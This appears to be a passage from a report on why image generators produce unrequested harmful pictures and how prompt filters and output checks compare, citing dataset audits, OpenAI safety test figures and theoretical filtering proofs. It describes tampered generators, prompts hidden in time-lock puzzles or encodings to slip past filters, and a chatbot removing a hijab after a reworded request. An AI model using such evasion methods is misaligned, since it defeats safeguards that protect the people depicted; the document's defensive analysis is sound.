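Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found an example of this in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 414 million captioned pictures from the web. When they typed ordinary words such as "Latina" and "aunty" into the collection's search tool, it returned pornography, although the compilers had said that less than 1% of the collection was unsuitable for viewing at work.

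The search tool itself might have caused the problem, so they also counted captions. Of the 37,769 captions containing "Latina", 28% had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption itself or the web address. The share was 16% for "nun" and 34% for "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. The count was crude, since one of the terms, "hot", also appears in captions about food and weather. But even if half the matches for "Latina" were false, the remaining 14% would be far above the overall figure.

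*Into the LAION's Den*, by Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, compared samples of captions from LAION-400M and a successor containing 2 billion pictures. Hateful captions were rare in both, but nearly 12% more frequent in the larger collection. Filtering by the pictures alone left some hateful captions in place, so a model could still be trained on a harmless-looking picture with a hateful caption.

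Generated pictures show a similar pattern. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on a later LAION collection. They asked it for front-facing photographs of people, varying only the gender and the country or continent. A detector scored each picture from 0 to 1 for sexual suggestiveness. The average was 0.04 for men and 0.26 for women. Averages for women from particular countries ranged from 0.13 for Japan to 0.77 for Venezuela, with the UK at 0.16.

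These are average scores, so 0.77 doesn't mean 77% of the pictures were sexualised. Something closer to a rate comes from the model's own safety checker, which blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures of women from Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, or about 11%. That is high for a request that amounts to a passport photo, although the checker makes mistakes and many suggestive pictures would not break a provider's rules.

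Ghosh and Caliskan cautiously connect these results with the LAION captions, describing the pictures as partly a sign of bias in the training data. The connection is an inference, because they did not train a second model on cleaner data to see whether the pattern disappeared.

In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (2022), Wolfe, Yang and colleagues tested nine versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a description fits a picture. Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text encoder.

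Researchers used standard photographs of ten women showing the same emotions, once in a black shirt and once in a bra. Seven of the nine versions of CLIP they tested associated descriptions that mentioned anger more closely with the clothed photographs, and descriptions that omitted it more closely with the partly undressed ones. Five versions showed the same effect for sadness, but most showed no reliable effect for happiness. A captioning program built on CLIP used emotion words less than half as often when the women were partly undressed.

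Another experiment used ordinary photographs of scientists, doctors and chief executives, with 20 women and 20 men in each group. Compared with the photographs of men, those of women were closer to sexual descriptions than to descriptions of the job. The effect was statistically significant in eight of the nine versions for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The version whose text encoder was used in an early Stable Diffusion model showed the effect for business and medicine but not for science. It also showed no reliable effect for anger.

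The associations exist, but they are uneven. The experiments with adults measured how CLIP connects words and pictures, not how strongly those connections affect the images a generator produces.

### Does harmful training data cause unrequested harm?

The best test is an experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, who varied the share of unsafe images in the training data from zero to 9.6%. If these images were the main source of unrequested harm, safe prompts should have produced harmful images more often as the share rose.

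Each model produced between 5 and 15 unsafe images from the 1,000 safe prompts, and the number showed no trend as the share of unsafe pictures in the training data grew. Of the two models trained on the largest share of unsafe pictures, one produced the fewest unsafe images and the other the most. With adversarial prompts, by contrast, the rate of unsafe images rose from 18.3% for the model trained on no unsafe pictures to 29.2% for a model whose training pictures were 9.6% unsafe.

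One reading is that unsafe training pictures make a model better at drawing harmful scenes when a prompt pushes it towards them, but no more likely to add them unprompted. But the test could easily have missed a modest effect, because each model produced so few unsafe images that even a doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The captions may also matter. In LAION, ordinary words such as "Latina" often appeared with pornography. Friedrich and colleagues used AI-generated pictures, most with detailed captions that AI had written or improved. If an explicit picture's caption clearly describes it as explicit, the model is probably less likely to learn to associate explicit content with ordinary words. This could explain why the experiment and the LAION audits seem to disagree, but none of these studies varied the captions to test it.

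Mindgard's founder suggests that training material explains the difference between ChatGPT's violent pictures and Grok's, but this claim is weaker still. Differences in later training, prompt rewriting or filters would also fit what he saw. Testing his explanation would require access to the companies' training data and, preferably, the chance to retrain one of the models.

Sometimes the model gets the scene wrong because it misinterprets a word. *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes work with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India, where participants collected about 26,000 image failures. The organisers steered them towards harmlessly worded prompts. One participant in Ghana asked for a surgeon from the Ewe people and got a white man operating on a sheep.

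The likely explanation is that "ewe" meant a female sheep in most of the English captions the model learned from. The same kind of mistake could presumably turn an innocent request into a violent or sexual picture, but the surgeon example isn't evidence that it does. Stereotypes and bias were the most common harm in the collection, and sexually explicit images were a small part of it.

### When another model rewrites the prompt

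A language model can expand the parent's short request into a detailed description, which often improves the picture. If it turns "guests and balloons" into a paragraph with bunting, a magician and a clown, the generator draws what that paragraph describes. A text check could find the clown in the expanded version, but not in the parent's original words.

*Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* (Pladet, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined this kind of rewriting in OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The system translated Dutch prompts into English and added details to both Dutch and English prompts. Pladet used Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic text is, to score the prompts before and after rewriting. Rewriting often made the prompts look safer, except for Dutch prompts about violence.

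This mostly counts against the idea that rewriting adds harm, but it doesn't settle the question for ordinary requests, because Pladet's prompts described violent or sexual scenes, 500 of each in both languages. A language model that tones down a prompt about a shooting might still add harmful details to one about a birthday party.

Toxicity scores also don't reliably predict how safe the resulting picture will be, as the I2P prompts showed. When Pladet graded the pictures by hand, DALL-E 3's pictures for violent prompts were often less safe than Stable Diffusion 1.5's, even though rewriting had generally lowered the English prompts' toxicity scores. The two generators differ in too many other ways to attribute the less safe pictures to the rewriting.

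A company could test this directly and fairly easily by generating images from both the original and rewritten versions of several thousand harmless prompts, then comparing the rates of violating images. Until someone publishes such a test, rewriting is a plausible cause of unrequested harm, but the Delft results give it little support. Those results are also old, since OpenAI has moved on to newer generators.

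### Harmless parts that add up to something harmful

A model could still generate a clown even if its provider removed every clown from the training pictures. It might have learned about red noses from reindeer, curly wigs from a costume catalogue and enormous shoes from a cartoon, and then put all three on one party guest.

Friedrich and colleagues think something like this happened in their experiment. They had removed every picture their main classifier flagged from the training data, but the model still produced unsafe images for 18.3% of adversarial prompts. The classifier may have missed some unsafe pictures, so they trained another model only on pictures that four different classifiers all labeled safe. Across the full set of 10,000 prompts, the rate of unsafe images fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%.

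They also tried a different text encoder that other researchers had trained to steer away from unsafe content. This reduced the rate to 9.6%, so part of the problem seems to depend on how the encoder represents the prompt. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the model's ability to combine individually safe pictures into unsafe scenes. They reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, not by tracing any image back to its parts. The result is also little evidence of how often models do this in response to ordinary requests.

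Other combinations are harmful because of what they mean to viewers. Participants in the study by Rastogi and colleagues objected to pictures of a national flag used as a sofa cover, people wearing sandals in a temple and Christmas carol singers outside a mosque, although the things in each picture are unobjectionable separately. The prompts named the things that clashed, and most of these pictures would probably not break a provider's rules. But they show how hard it would be to list every combination that somebody might find offensive.

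Words inside a picture can also make it harmful. Newer generators can draw legible signs, labels and captions, and Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* that the surrounding picture can change what a word seems to mean. A term that security specialists use for breaking into a computer system can look like a sexual joke beside a different image. They give examples but don't measure how often this happens.

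They do measure how well software detects openly offensive words in pictures, using a benchmark called ToxicBench. A text classifier recognised all the offensive words in the prompts. The researchers then used software to read the words from the generated pictures and ran the same classifier on them. It caught 91% of the offensive pictures from FLUX but only 50% of those from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. Small spelling mistakes were enough to make it miss insults that a person could still recognise. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which was designed for sexual imagery, flagged between 27% and 46% of the offensive pictures, depending on the generator.

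Openly offensive words are therefore easier to find in the prompt than in the image, the reverse of the garden party example. A word that is offensive only beside a particular picture is harder to catch with either method, because neither examines the word and the picture together.

### Photographs of real people

When someone uploads a photograph, the harm may depend on who is in it and what that person has agreed to. A generated picture of an invented adult in a swimsuit may be acceptable, but the same picture made from a colleague's staff photograph could humiliate her.

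Suppose the provider relaxes its ban and allows clown pictures of any adult who consents. A man uploads his own portrait and asks for a wig and a red nose for a funny birthday invitation. A colleague then uploads the same portrait with the same prompt to mock him. The system may return the same picture both times, but only the colleague has broken the rule.

This cause follows from a rule that depends on consent, so no experiment is needed to establish it. Even a perfect analysis of the photograph, the prompt and the finished image could not distinguish the two requests. The provider would have to know who was asking and what the man had agreed to, or refuse this kind of edit to everyone. The same would be true if the system animated the portrait.

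People can also receive sexualised pictures of themselves that they didn't want. Wolfe and colleagues mention Lensa, an AI photo editor that caused public anger by sexualising pictures of women, but not of men, without their consent. A woman who uploads a selfie for a flattering portrait isn't trying to get a sexualised image, whereas the tester who produced Mindgard's nude deepfakes of public figures was trying to get a forbidden one.

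Lensa was built on CLIP, so the sexual associations that Wolfe and colleagues measured may have contributed. But they did not test the app itself or say how many users were affected.

### Models that someone has tampered with

The causes so far don't require anyone to tamper with the model, but tampering can also lead to harmful content. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, showed experimentally that a maliciously altered model can produce unsafe images from plain prompts, such as a request for a photo of a cat. The effect also spread to prompts the researchers had not targeted, partly because those prompts involved concepts similar to the targeted ones. For example, if someone altered a generator to add clowns to pictures of birthday cakes, clowns might also appear in pictures of wedding cakes.

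That side effect could help people notice the tampering, but it also means the harm could reach users whose requests had nothing to do with the attacker's aim.

The risk of tampering is most obvious for models that people download from strangers. A company that trains and runs its own generator has more control, although it may still use training data or components from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues showed that tampering can work, but not how many altered models are in circulation. Nothing in the published accounts of the ChatGPT, Grok or Copilot Designer cases points to tampering, and ordinary gap-filling is a simpler explanation for a harmful picture that appears once in a hundred attempts.

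## Why does a prompt filter miss these requests?

The prompt filter checks the parent's request for a garden party before any picture exists, so it has to predict from the words whether the picture will break a rule. But the picture also depends on the model, any photograph the parent uploads and the random noise the model starts from, so the text contains only part of the information the filter needs.

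### One prompt, many pictures

Suppose the parent sends the same request 100 times to the provider that bans clowns. Ninety-nine pictures show guests and balloons, and one has a clown beside the cake. The filter gets the same words each time, so it either allows all 100 requests and lets the clown through, or blocks all 100 and prevents 99 acceptable pictures.

In general, if a prompt produces a violating image with probability p, allowing it is wrong with probability p and blocking it is wrong with probability 1 − p. The error rate of the best fixed verdict is therefore

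min(p, 1 − p)

which is zero only for prompts that always or never produce a violating image.

Even a filter that used the exact odds would run into this limit. Of the 1,000 party requests from earlier, 980 lead to a clown 1% of the time, and the 20 with striped tents lead to one 50% of the time. Blocking the tent requests would prevent about ten clowns and refuse about ten harmless pictures, but about ten more clowns would still get through from the other 980 requests. To stop those too, the filter would have to refuse all 980, about 970 of which would have produced harmless pictures.

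Friedrich and colleagues measured how common such mixed prompts are. They took 256 of their test prompts, most of them adversarial, and ran each one 16 times on a model trained without the images their main classifier had flagged. Of these prompts, 57% never produced an unsafe image, 2% always did, and 40% sometimes did. Unsafe images made up 15.6% of the total, and the prompts that always produced them can account for only about two of those percentage points. So well over four-fifths of the unsafe images came from prompts that also produced safe ones.

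Some of this variation may come from the automated judge, which could score similar borderline pictures differently. But 16 attempts are too few to reveal a small risk. A prompt with a 1% chance of producing an unsafe image on each attempt would produce none in 16 attempts about 85% of the time, so some of the 57% probably belong in the mixed group.

Whether a prompt should be blocked can also depend on the model. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on the same pictures by the same method, varying only the random numbers used in training. The models' average rates of unsafe images ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. Further training on about 3,000 harmless pictures raised one model's rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. The test prompts stayed the same, so a filter that read only the prompts would have made the same decisions for every model.

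A filter that reads only the prompt also misses what an uploaded picture shows. If someone uploads a photograph of a man in a curly wig and face paint and asks for brighter colours, the result is a picture of a clown, but the text mentions only colours. This gap is easier to close, because the photograph exists before the generator starts. The joint analysis of picture and prompt that OpenAI describes for Images 2.5 can catch such a request, but it still can't examine what the model is about to add.

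### What better filters fix and what they leave

Word lists miss any wording their compilers didn't think of. Brack and colleagues found that a list used in the Nibbler challenge banned "blood" but not "bleeding", and left out "murder". They concluded that such lists are useful at best as a first step in a larger system.

How much a word list catches depends heavily on the prompts. *JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, tested ten prompt filters on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users and 5,750 harmful ones. The word list caught 16% of the harmful prompts. A list can do much better when prompts name the risky content plainly, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

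Trained classifiers can recognise wording that isn't on any list. Jin and colleagues tested three small ones, and the best caught 83% of the harmful prompts. But a classifier can do badly on kinds of harm that its training examples don't cover. Another of the three caught 68% of the sexual prompts but only 5% of those that asked for shocking content.

Classifiers can also react to how people write instead of what they ask for. Kim, Choi and Kim (*Not Safe for All*, 2026) had a language model translate 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English, then compared how three text filters classified the different versions. One open classifier wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless prompts in standard English, but 44% of the same prompts in Chicano English. OpenAI's moderation tool for developers caught 30% of the harmful prompts in standard English, and three to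 five percentage points fewer in African American and Jamaican English.

The researchers checked that the translations kept their meaning by having a different model translate them back. They also added random typos to the standard prompts until the text had changed by a similar amount, and found that typos did not explain the effect. Dialect changed the classifiers' verdicts but had little effect on the generated images. Training one of the classifiers on equal shares of each dialect removed the gap. That fixes an unfairness, but it only makes the classifier judge prompts more consistently.

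The 30% shouldn't be read as the failure rate of ChatGPT's own filter, because OpenAI describes different checks for its image generator. The test prompts also covered 14 kinds of harm, some of which the moderation tool may not be meant to catch.

A reasoning model can understand paraphrases and apply a rule without being trained on examples of it. In Jin and colleagues' test, GPT-4o caught 91% of the harmful prompts, more than any other filter, but also flagged 55% of the harmless ones. Adding a few worked examples to its instructions lowered those rates to 87% and 29%. Newer models probably judge prompts better than GPT-4o.

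But better judgement doesn't solve the parent's problem. A reasoning model might infer that children's parties sometimes have entertainers, who are sometimes clowns. That is true of every party request, so it gives no reason to block this one in particular. Even with a more accurate estimate of the 1% risk, the model can't predict whether this picture will be the one in a hundred.

People also have difficulty recognizing these requests. When Jin and colleagues asked human annotators to relabel the I2P prompts, the annotators classed 36% as safe or irrelevant to image safety and another 35% as copyright problems. Careful readers thus found nothing wrong with many prompts that were in the collection because of their pictures, though the relabelling doesn't measure how often those prompts lead to harmful pictures.

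This also affects what the scores in that test mean. Jin and colleagues graded the filters against people's judgements of the prompts, not against the pictures generated from them. A filter that let the garden party prompt through would be marked correct whether or not the picture included a clown.

Another weakness is that a filter and a generator can interpret the same text differently, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) found. *InGuard* tries to reduce this mismatch by using the generator's own text encoder. It averages the numbers the encoder produces from the prompt into a fixed-length list, which a classifier rates for pornography and gore. It blocks the prompt before generation if either rating reaches a threshold, and the thresholds vary by generator. This reduces the mismatch and takes some account of the generator, but averaging may lose detail, and the check still happens before the random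 noise has any effect.

### What computer scientists have proved

A prompt filter can miss these requests even when no one is attacking the system. Two groups of researchers have also proved that filters have limits against deliberate attacks. Their proofs concern language models, which output text, so applying them to images takes some care.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that sort text by its meaning instead of looking for particular words. It starts from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Prompts and answers can contain programs, so no filter can always judge them correctly by what those programs do.

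This argument assumes programs with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers and prompts, which are finite, although virus detection shows how hard the problem remains in practice. The theorem applies even less directly to a typical diffusion model, which stops after a set number of steps. Anyone with the model and the starting noise can find out whether a prompt will produce a clown by generating the image, but that is a check on the output, not the prompt.

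Their other main result, about outputs, assumes that a model can encode its answer at the user's request, that the user can decode it, and that the filter doesn't know the code. It also assumes that a forbidden answer is still forbidden when encoded. Under those conditions, any innocent answer could be the coded form of a forbidden one, so a consistent filter has to block everything or allow everything. For example, if a user and a model have agreed that "teapot" means "clown", the filter can't tell whether a sentence about a teapot is about a clown.

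This matters less for pictures. Someone who sees only a teapot won't be distressed by it, whatever the teapot stands for. To hide a harmful picture in a harmless-looking one, the generator would have to encode all its visual detail precisely enough for the user to recover it, which is a lot to assume of today's image models.

Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a person can combine harmless pieces. Someone could request a wig, a red nose and a pair of enormous shoes in separate pictures, then put them together. A check that examines one request or picture at a time would find nothing to block. But this person has to know what to assemble and be willing to do the work, which rules out the parent.

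*Position* (2024), the published version of the paper, describes the results as fundamental limits on verifying what outputs mean and on spotting harmful combinations. The proof about coded answers does not cover prompt filters. The closest result for prompt filters came two years after the original paper.

### Why a cheaper filter is at a disadvantage

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't inspect the model's inner workings. It also assumes that people's harmless prompts are varied and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers.

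The standard example uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by 77 and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the result. After ten rounds the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024, but with these factors only the remainder of 1,024 after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 matters. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. In a real puzzle, the number used in place of 77 is far too large for the solver to factorise and there are many more rounds, so the solver has to do the squarings one after another.

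In the proof, an attacker locks a forbidden request inside a puzzle that looks like random data. Writing an ordinary prompt for a party picture involves many arbitrary choices, such as whether to include bunting or balloons. The attacker uses the puzzle data to make these choices, so the finished prompt reads like any other party request. A model with enough time can recover the data, solve the puzzle and carry out the hidden request. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

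Ball and colleagues conclude that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model, and some way of writing harmful prompts for it, that defeats every filter that runs much faster than the model. The model in their proof has a special mode that looks for hidden puzzles, which they accept may seem contrived. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside filter should work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This rules out a fast filter that works for every model, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT or Grok contains anything like the special mode.

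A small, quick filter can miss what a larger image model will draw from an ordinary request. Suppose a parent asks for a party like the one in a child's favourite picture book, which has a clown in it. A large model that has learned the story may draw the clown, while the filter may recognise only the title of a children's book. A filter as capable as the model would require the provider to pay for a second large model on every request. Ball and colleagues also ask why anyone would still need the untrusted model if the filter were equally capable.

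That argument is weaker for image generators than for chatbots, because the filter isn't always the smaller system. The largest model in Meta's Llama Guard family of safety filters has about 12 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The generator in Friedrich and colleagues' main experiment had 1.2 billion, plus a text encoder with about 2 billion. In commercial products, a large language model may interpret or expand the prompt first, which could make the filter the smaller system again. But even with more computing power, a very large filter couldn't predict what the random noise will lead to unless it generated the image.

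### How far the proofs reach

Both groups prove that some harmful requests can get past a filter, but they don't prove that common ones must. Ball and colleagues note that ordinary prompts would almost never trigger the hidden mode in their model, so the proof gives almost no reason to expect a clown in the garden party image. The parent is at risk because the prompt leaves details open, and that risk would remain even if there were no attackers.

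The proofs matter more for disguised requests, because the people making them want a forbidden picture and can try again. Even then, proving that a successful prompt exists doesn't show how long finding it would take. An even more general proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), has the same limitation. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The adapted proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. NIST, the American standards agency where Vassilev works, explains that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and that defenders can still make them hard to find.

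Ball and colleagues also prove that a model could produce harmful answers that no efficient output filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The proof relies on harm that becomes apparent only after more work than the filter can do. One of their examples is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers.

In most violating images, the harm is visible once the picture exists, as with a severed limb. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The main exceptions are edits that are acceptable only with consent, since the finished picture doesn't show whether, for example, a man shown in a wig agreed to the edit.

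### Why providers filter prompts anyway

A prompt filter is worth running even if it misses some requests. Many people who want a forbidden picture ask for it openly, and modern filters block most of these direct requests. In Jin and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4o, caught 90% of the sexual prompts and 92% of those about physical harm.

The simpler filters are also very fast. The word list took about a millisecond per prompt, and the small classifiers took 17 to 31 milliseconds. Three basic image classifiers in the same study took 145 to 207 milliseconds per picture, and they could start only after a generator had made the picture, which takes much more computation than classifying it.

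For some kinds of content, preventing the image from being made matters more than saving money. Blocking a request for a sexual image of a child means the image never exists, even on the provider's own servers, which withholding a finished image can't achieve. The prompt can also contain evidence that the image lacks. For example, a user may write that an edit is meant to humiliate a colleague, when the finished portrait could pass for a harmless joke.

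*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a detector that can stop an unsafe picture before the generator finishes it. The detector reads the generator's internal responses to the prompt during the first steps of drawing. The starting noise is already set by then, so the detector can use information that no prompt filter has.

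## Does checking the finished image work better?

Checking the finished image worked better in OpenAI's own test of Images 2.0. The output check caught 87% of the violating images, while the prompt filter caught 77%. In thinking mode, where the model reasons before generating an image, the output check caught 77% and the prompt filter caught 48%.

The April 2026 test is unusually informative because OpenAI compared both checks on the same images. It ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce violating images, and an automated grader decided which images broke the rules. For each violating image, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt filter would have stopped the request and whether the output check would have withheld the image. Thinking mode produced so few violating images on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

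| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the output check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by both | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the output check only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt filter only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

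In standard mode, a prompt filter alone would have let 156 of the 685 violating images reach a user. An output check alone would have let through 87, and both together let through 27. In thinking mode, the prompt filter alone would have let through 242 of the 464 violating images, more than half, and the output check alone would have let through 107. Both together let through 58.

The output check did better than the prompt filter in both modes, by a margin far too large to be chance. But dropping the prompt filter would have roughly tripled the number of escapes in standard mode and nearly doubled it in thinking mode. A prompt can reveal something that is hard to see in the image. Under the clown ban, for example, someone might ask for a clown at the far end of a crowded street. The image check might mistake the resulting small smudge of red and white for a parasol, but a prompt filter can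 still catch the word "clown".

### Do the two checks miss the same images?

Two checks add most to each other if their misses are unrelated. In standard mode the output check missed 12.7% of the violating images and the prompt filter missed 22.8%. If one miss had no bearing on the other, the share that both missed would be

0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 0.029

or about 20 of the 685 images. The actual number was 27. The same sum for thinking mode gives about 56, and the actual number was 58.

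That is close to independence. Even the seven extra escapes in standard mode are weak evidence of a shared blind spot, because a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

The two checks may well miss the same images more often than chance would predict, because some kinds of harm are probably harder for both to detect. Suppose half of all violating images are easy to detect, and each check misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard, and each check misses 30%. Each check then misses 20% overall, so multiplying the two rates predicts that 4% of violating images will escape both. The actual figure is 5%, the average of 1% for the easy images and 9% for the hard ones, even though the checks share no flaw in this example.

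### Why did the prompt filter do so much worse in thinking mode?

Thinking mode turns many requests for forbidden pictures into safe ones, and it probably does this most often with requests that a prompt filter would also recognise. OpenAI says these safe transformations are why the share of violating images fell from 22.0% to 6.7%. It doesn't explain why the filter's recall dropped, but its figures allow a rough check.

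Scaled down to 3,112 images, the thinking results include about 208 violating images. About 100 of these came from requests that the filter would have caught, down 81% from 529 in standard mode. The other 108 came from requests that the filter would have missed, down only about 30% from 156. Because violations from blatant requests dropped much more than those from subtle ones, the filter's recall can fall even if the filter hasn't changed.

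The same thing happened to the output check, but to a lesser degree. The number of violating images it would have caught fell by 73%, and the number it would have missed fell by 45%.

This calculation assumes that OpenAI spread the extra runs evenly across the prompts, which can't be exactly true because 6,944 isn't a multiple of 3,112. Another possible explanation is that some of the harmful content entered after the filter had checked the prompt, since thinking mode can search the web and elaborate on a basic prompt before it generates the image. The published totals don't separate these two causes, and both may have contributed.

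Thinking mode had considerably lower combined recall than standard mode, 87.5% against 96.1%, but it was not less safe overall. In standard mode, 27 of 3,112 images (0.87%) were violating and got past both checks, compared with 58 of 6,944 (0.84%) in thinking mode.

### How much depends on the grader?

Recall doesn't count harmful images that the grader wrongly passed, which may favour the output check. The grader and the output check both examine images, so they could plausibly miss the same ones, and those misses wouldn't lower the output check's recall. The prompt filter examines text instead, so its recall benefits less from this omission.

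Suppose the grader overlooked some violating images in standard mode, and the output check missed all of them while the prompt filter caught its usual 77%. The two checks would have equal recall if the grader had overlooked about 90 images, or about one violating image in nine. That isn't absurd for an automated judge, even one that takes the consensus of ten judgements. In thinking mode, the grader would have had to overlook about 280 images, or 38% of the true total, so the output check's advantage there is much harder to attribute to the grader's mistakes.

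The grader could also make the opposite mistake and label a harmless picture as harmful. If the output check correctly passed that picture, OpenAI's method would count the pass as a miss.

The prompt filter probably did better because of the prompts chosen, many of which presumably stated or hinted at the intended image. The parent's garden party prompt contains no such hint, but an output check with 87% recall would cut a 1% risk of seeing a clown to about 0.13%, or one in 800.

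That is probably optimistic, because a clown the user asked for will tend to be in the middle of the image, while one the model added unasked may be half hidden behind a balloon. OpenAI has not published a test on harmless prompts, which would show whether output checks do worse on such incidental content.

### The September results

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, dated 8 September 2026, compares the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. A violating image would have reached the user for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare, and 1.64% with Images 2.0. Neither new model differed significantly from Images 2.0 in statistical tests, either overall or for any particular type of harm.

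OpenAI no longer reports separately what each check caught. It divides the prompts into those that led to a safe image, those that its safeguards blocked, and those that led to a violating image being shown. If every blocked prompt would have produced a violating image, the safeguards' combined recall was about 95% for Sunburst and 93% for both Flare and Images 2.0. These figures are upper limits, because some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless images. They also don't show whether the output check still outperformed the prompt filter.

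The Images 2.0 figures also show how much the test set matters. In April, 0.87% of its images were violating and got past both checks, compared with 1.64% in September. OpenAI may have changed some safeguards in between, but a different set of prompts is enough to explain a shift of that size. Images 2.5's September figure of 1.09% looks worse than Images 2.0's April figure, but Images 2.5 did slightly better when both models were tested on the same prompts.

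The statistically significant improvement was in the images the models produced. The share of prompts that yielded safe images rose from 75.2% for Images 2.0 to 77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare, so the checks had less to block.

The share of prompts that the safeguards blocked varied widely by type of harm. With Sunburst, they blocked 89% of the sexual prompts, and 10% led to a safe picture. For hate, they blocked 12%, and 88% led to a safe picture. Weak safeguards would therefore matter far more for sexual content, where the model itself prevents far fewer harmful images.

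The results for individual harms are hard to interpret because the numbers are small. For extremism, the share shown fell from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both new models. These percentages fit a set of only 39 prompts and, if so, the whole improvement would be one picture. The drop for sexual prompts, from 2.07% to 0.52% with Sunburst, fits a change from four pictures to one.

For both new models, the highest share shown was in the category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, at 2.86% and 3.27%. This category may be harder to judge because it is easier to see whether someone in a picture is naked than whether the picture helps someone commit a crime. However, the differences are too small to support a firm conclusion.

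### What did outside researchers find?

OpenAI tested its own safeguards with its own grader. Jin and colleagues, who tested prompt filters, also tested seven image checks against human labels. They generated images with ten models and kept 5,439 labelled harmful and 6,000 labelled harmless.

Three of the systems took part in both the prompt test and the image test:

| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful images caught | Harmless images blocked |
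|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 55% | 86% | 3% |
| Microsoft Azure's moderation tool | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool for developers | 44% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o's results support checking the image. Its recall was slightly lower when it checked images instead of prompts, but it blocked far less harmless content. Worked examples lowered its recall on prompts to about the same level as on images, yet checking prompts still led to about ten times as much over-blocking.

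The other two systems, by contrast, caught a larger share of the harmful prompts than of the harmful images, and OpenAI's developer tool missed 96% of the images. That tool isn't ChatGPT's own monitor, and it may not be built to detect some of the harms in the test, such as disinformation. Even so, a company that buys an image check could be badly wrong to assume it is stronger than a prompt filter.

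Simple image classifiers fell in between, catching 41% to 55% of the harmful pictures and blocking 4% to 6% of the harmless ones. Q16, which was used to measure many of the published rates of harmful output, caught the smallest share of these classifiers, at 41%. LlavaGuard, a larger model built to judge images, caught 45% and took 12.6 seconds per picture. OpenAI says the faster version of Images 2.6 can draw a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds. The two timings come from different hardware, but it would be hard to get users to accept a check that takes longer than drawing the picture.

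The columns for prompts and images aren't strictly comparable, because people labelled the prompts in one test and the pictures in the other. Jin and colleagues also used an existing harmfulness score to choose the prompts for the harmless pictures, presumably taking low-scoring ones. Pictures from such prompts may be unusually easy to recognise as harmless, so the 3% could be higher on real traffic. But GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

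Wrongly blocking even 3% of harmless images is a lot if violating images are rare. If 100 out of a million party pictures contained a forbidden clown, a check with GPT-4o's error rates would catch 86 of them and block about 29,000 harmless pictures, over 300 for each clown caught. A check with the error rates of Azure's tool would block only about 1,200 harmless pictures but catch just 21 clowns. A provider would have to choose a balance between the two or find a better check.

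In OpenAI's April test, the grader passed 2,427 of the standard-mode images, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of those either check would have blocked. That number would have shown how often the safeguards stop acceptable pictures from suspicious-sounding prompts, and could have hinted at which point the company chose.

### Consent, identity and purpose

Even an output check that is very good at recognising what is in a picture can miss a violation, because some rules depend on facts that the picture doesn't show. The portrait of the man with a red nose and wig looks the same whether he wanted it for an invitation or a colleague made it to mock him.

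In a more serious example, the Guardian's American newsroom asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman (Young, 2026, *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests*). ChatGPT and Grok did so, though both refused to remove a woman's dress. Gemini refused to remove the hijab, citing consent, but later produced a picture of the woman without it when the request was reworded. Claude replied that it cannot edit images and would not remove someone's hijab.

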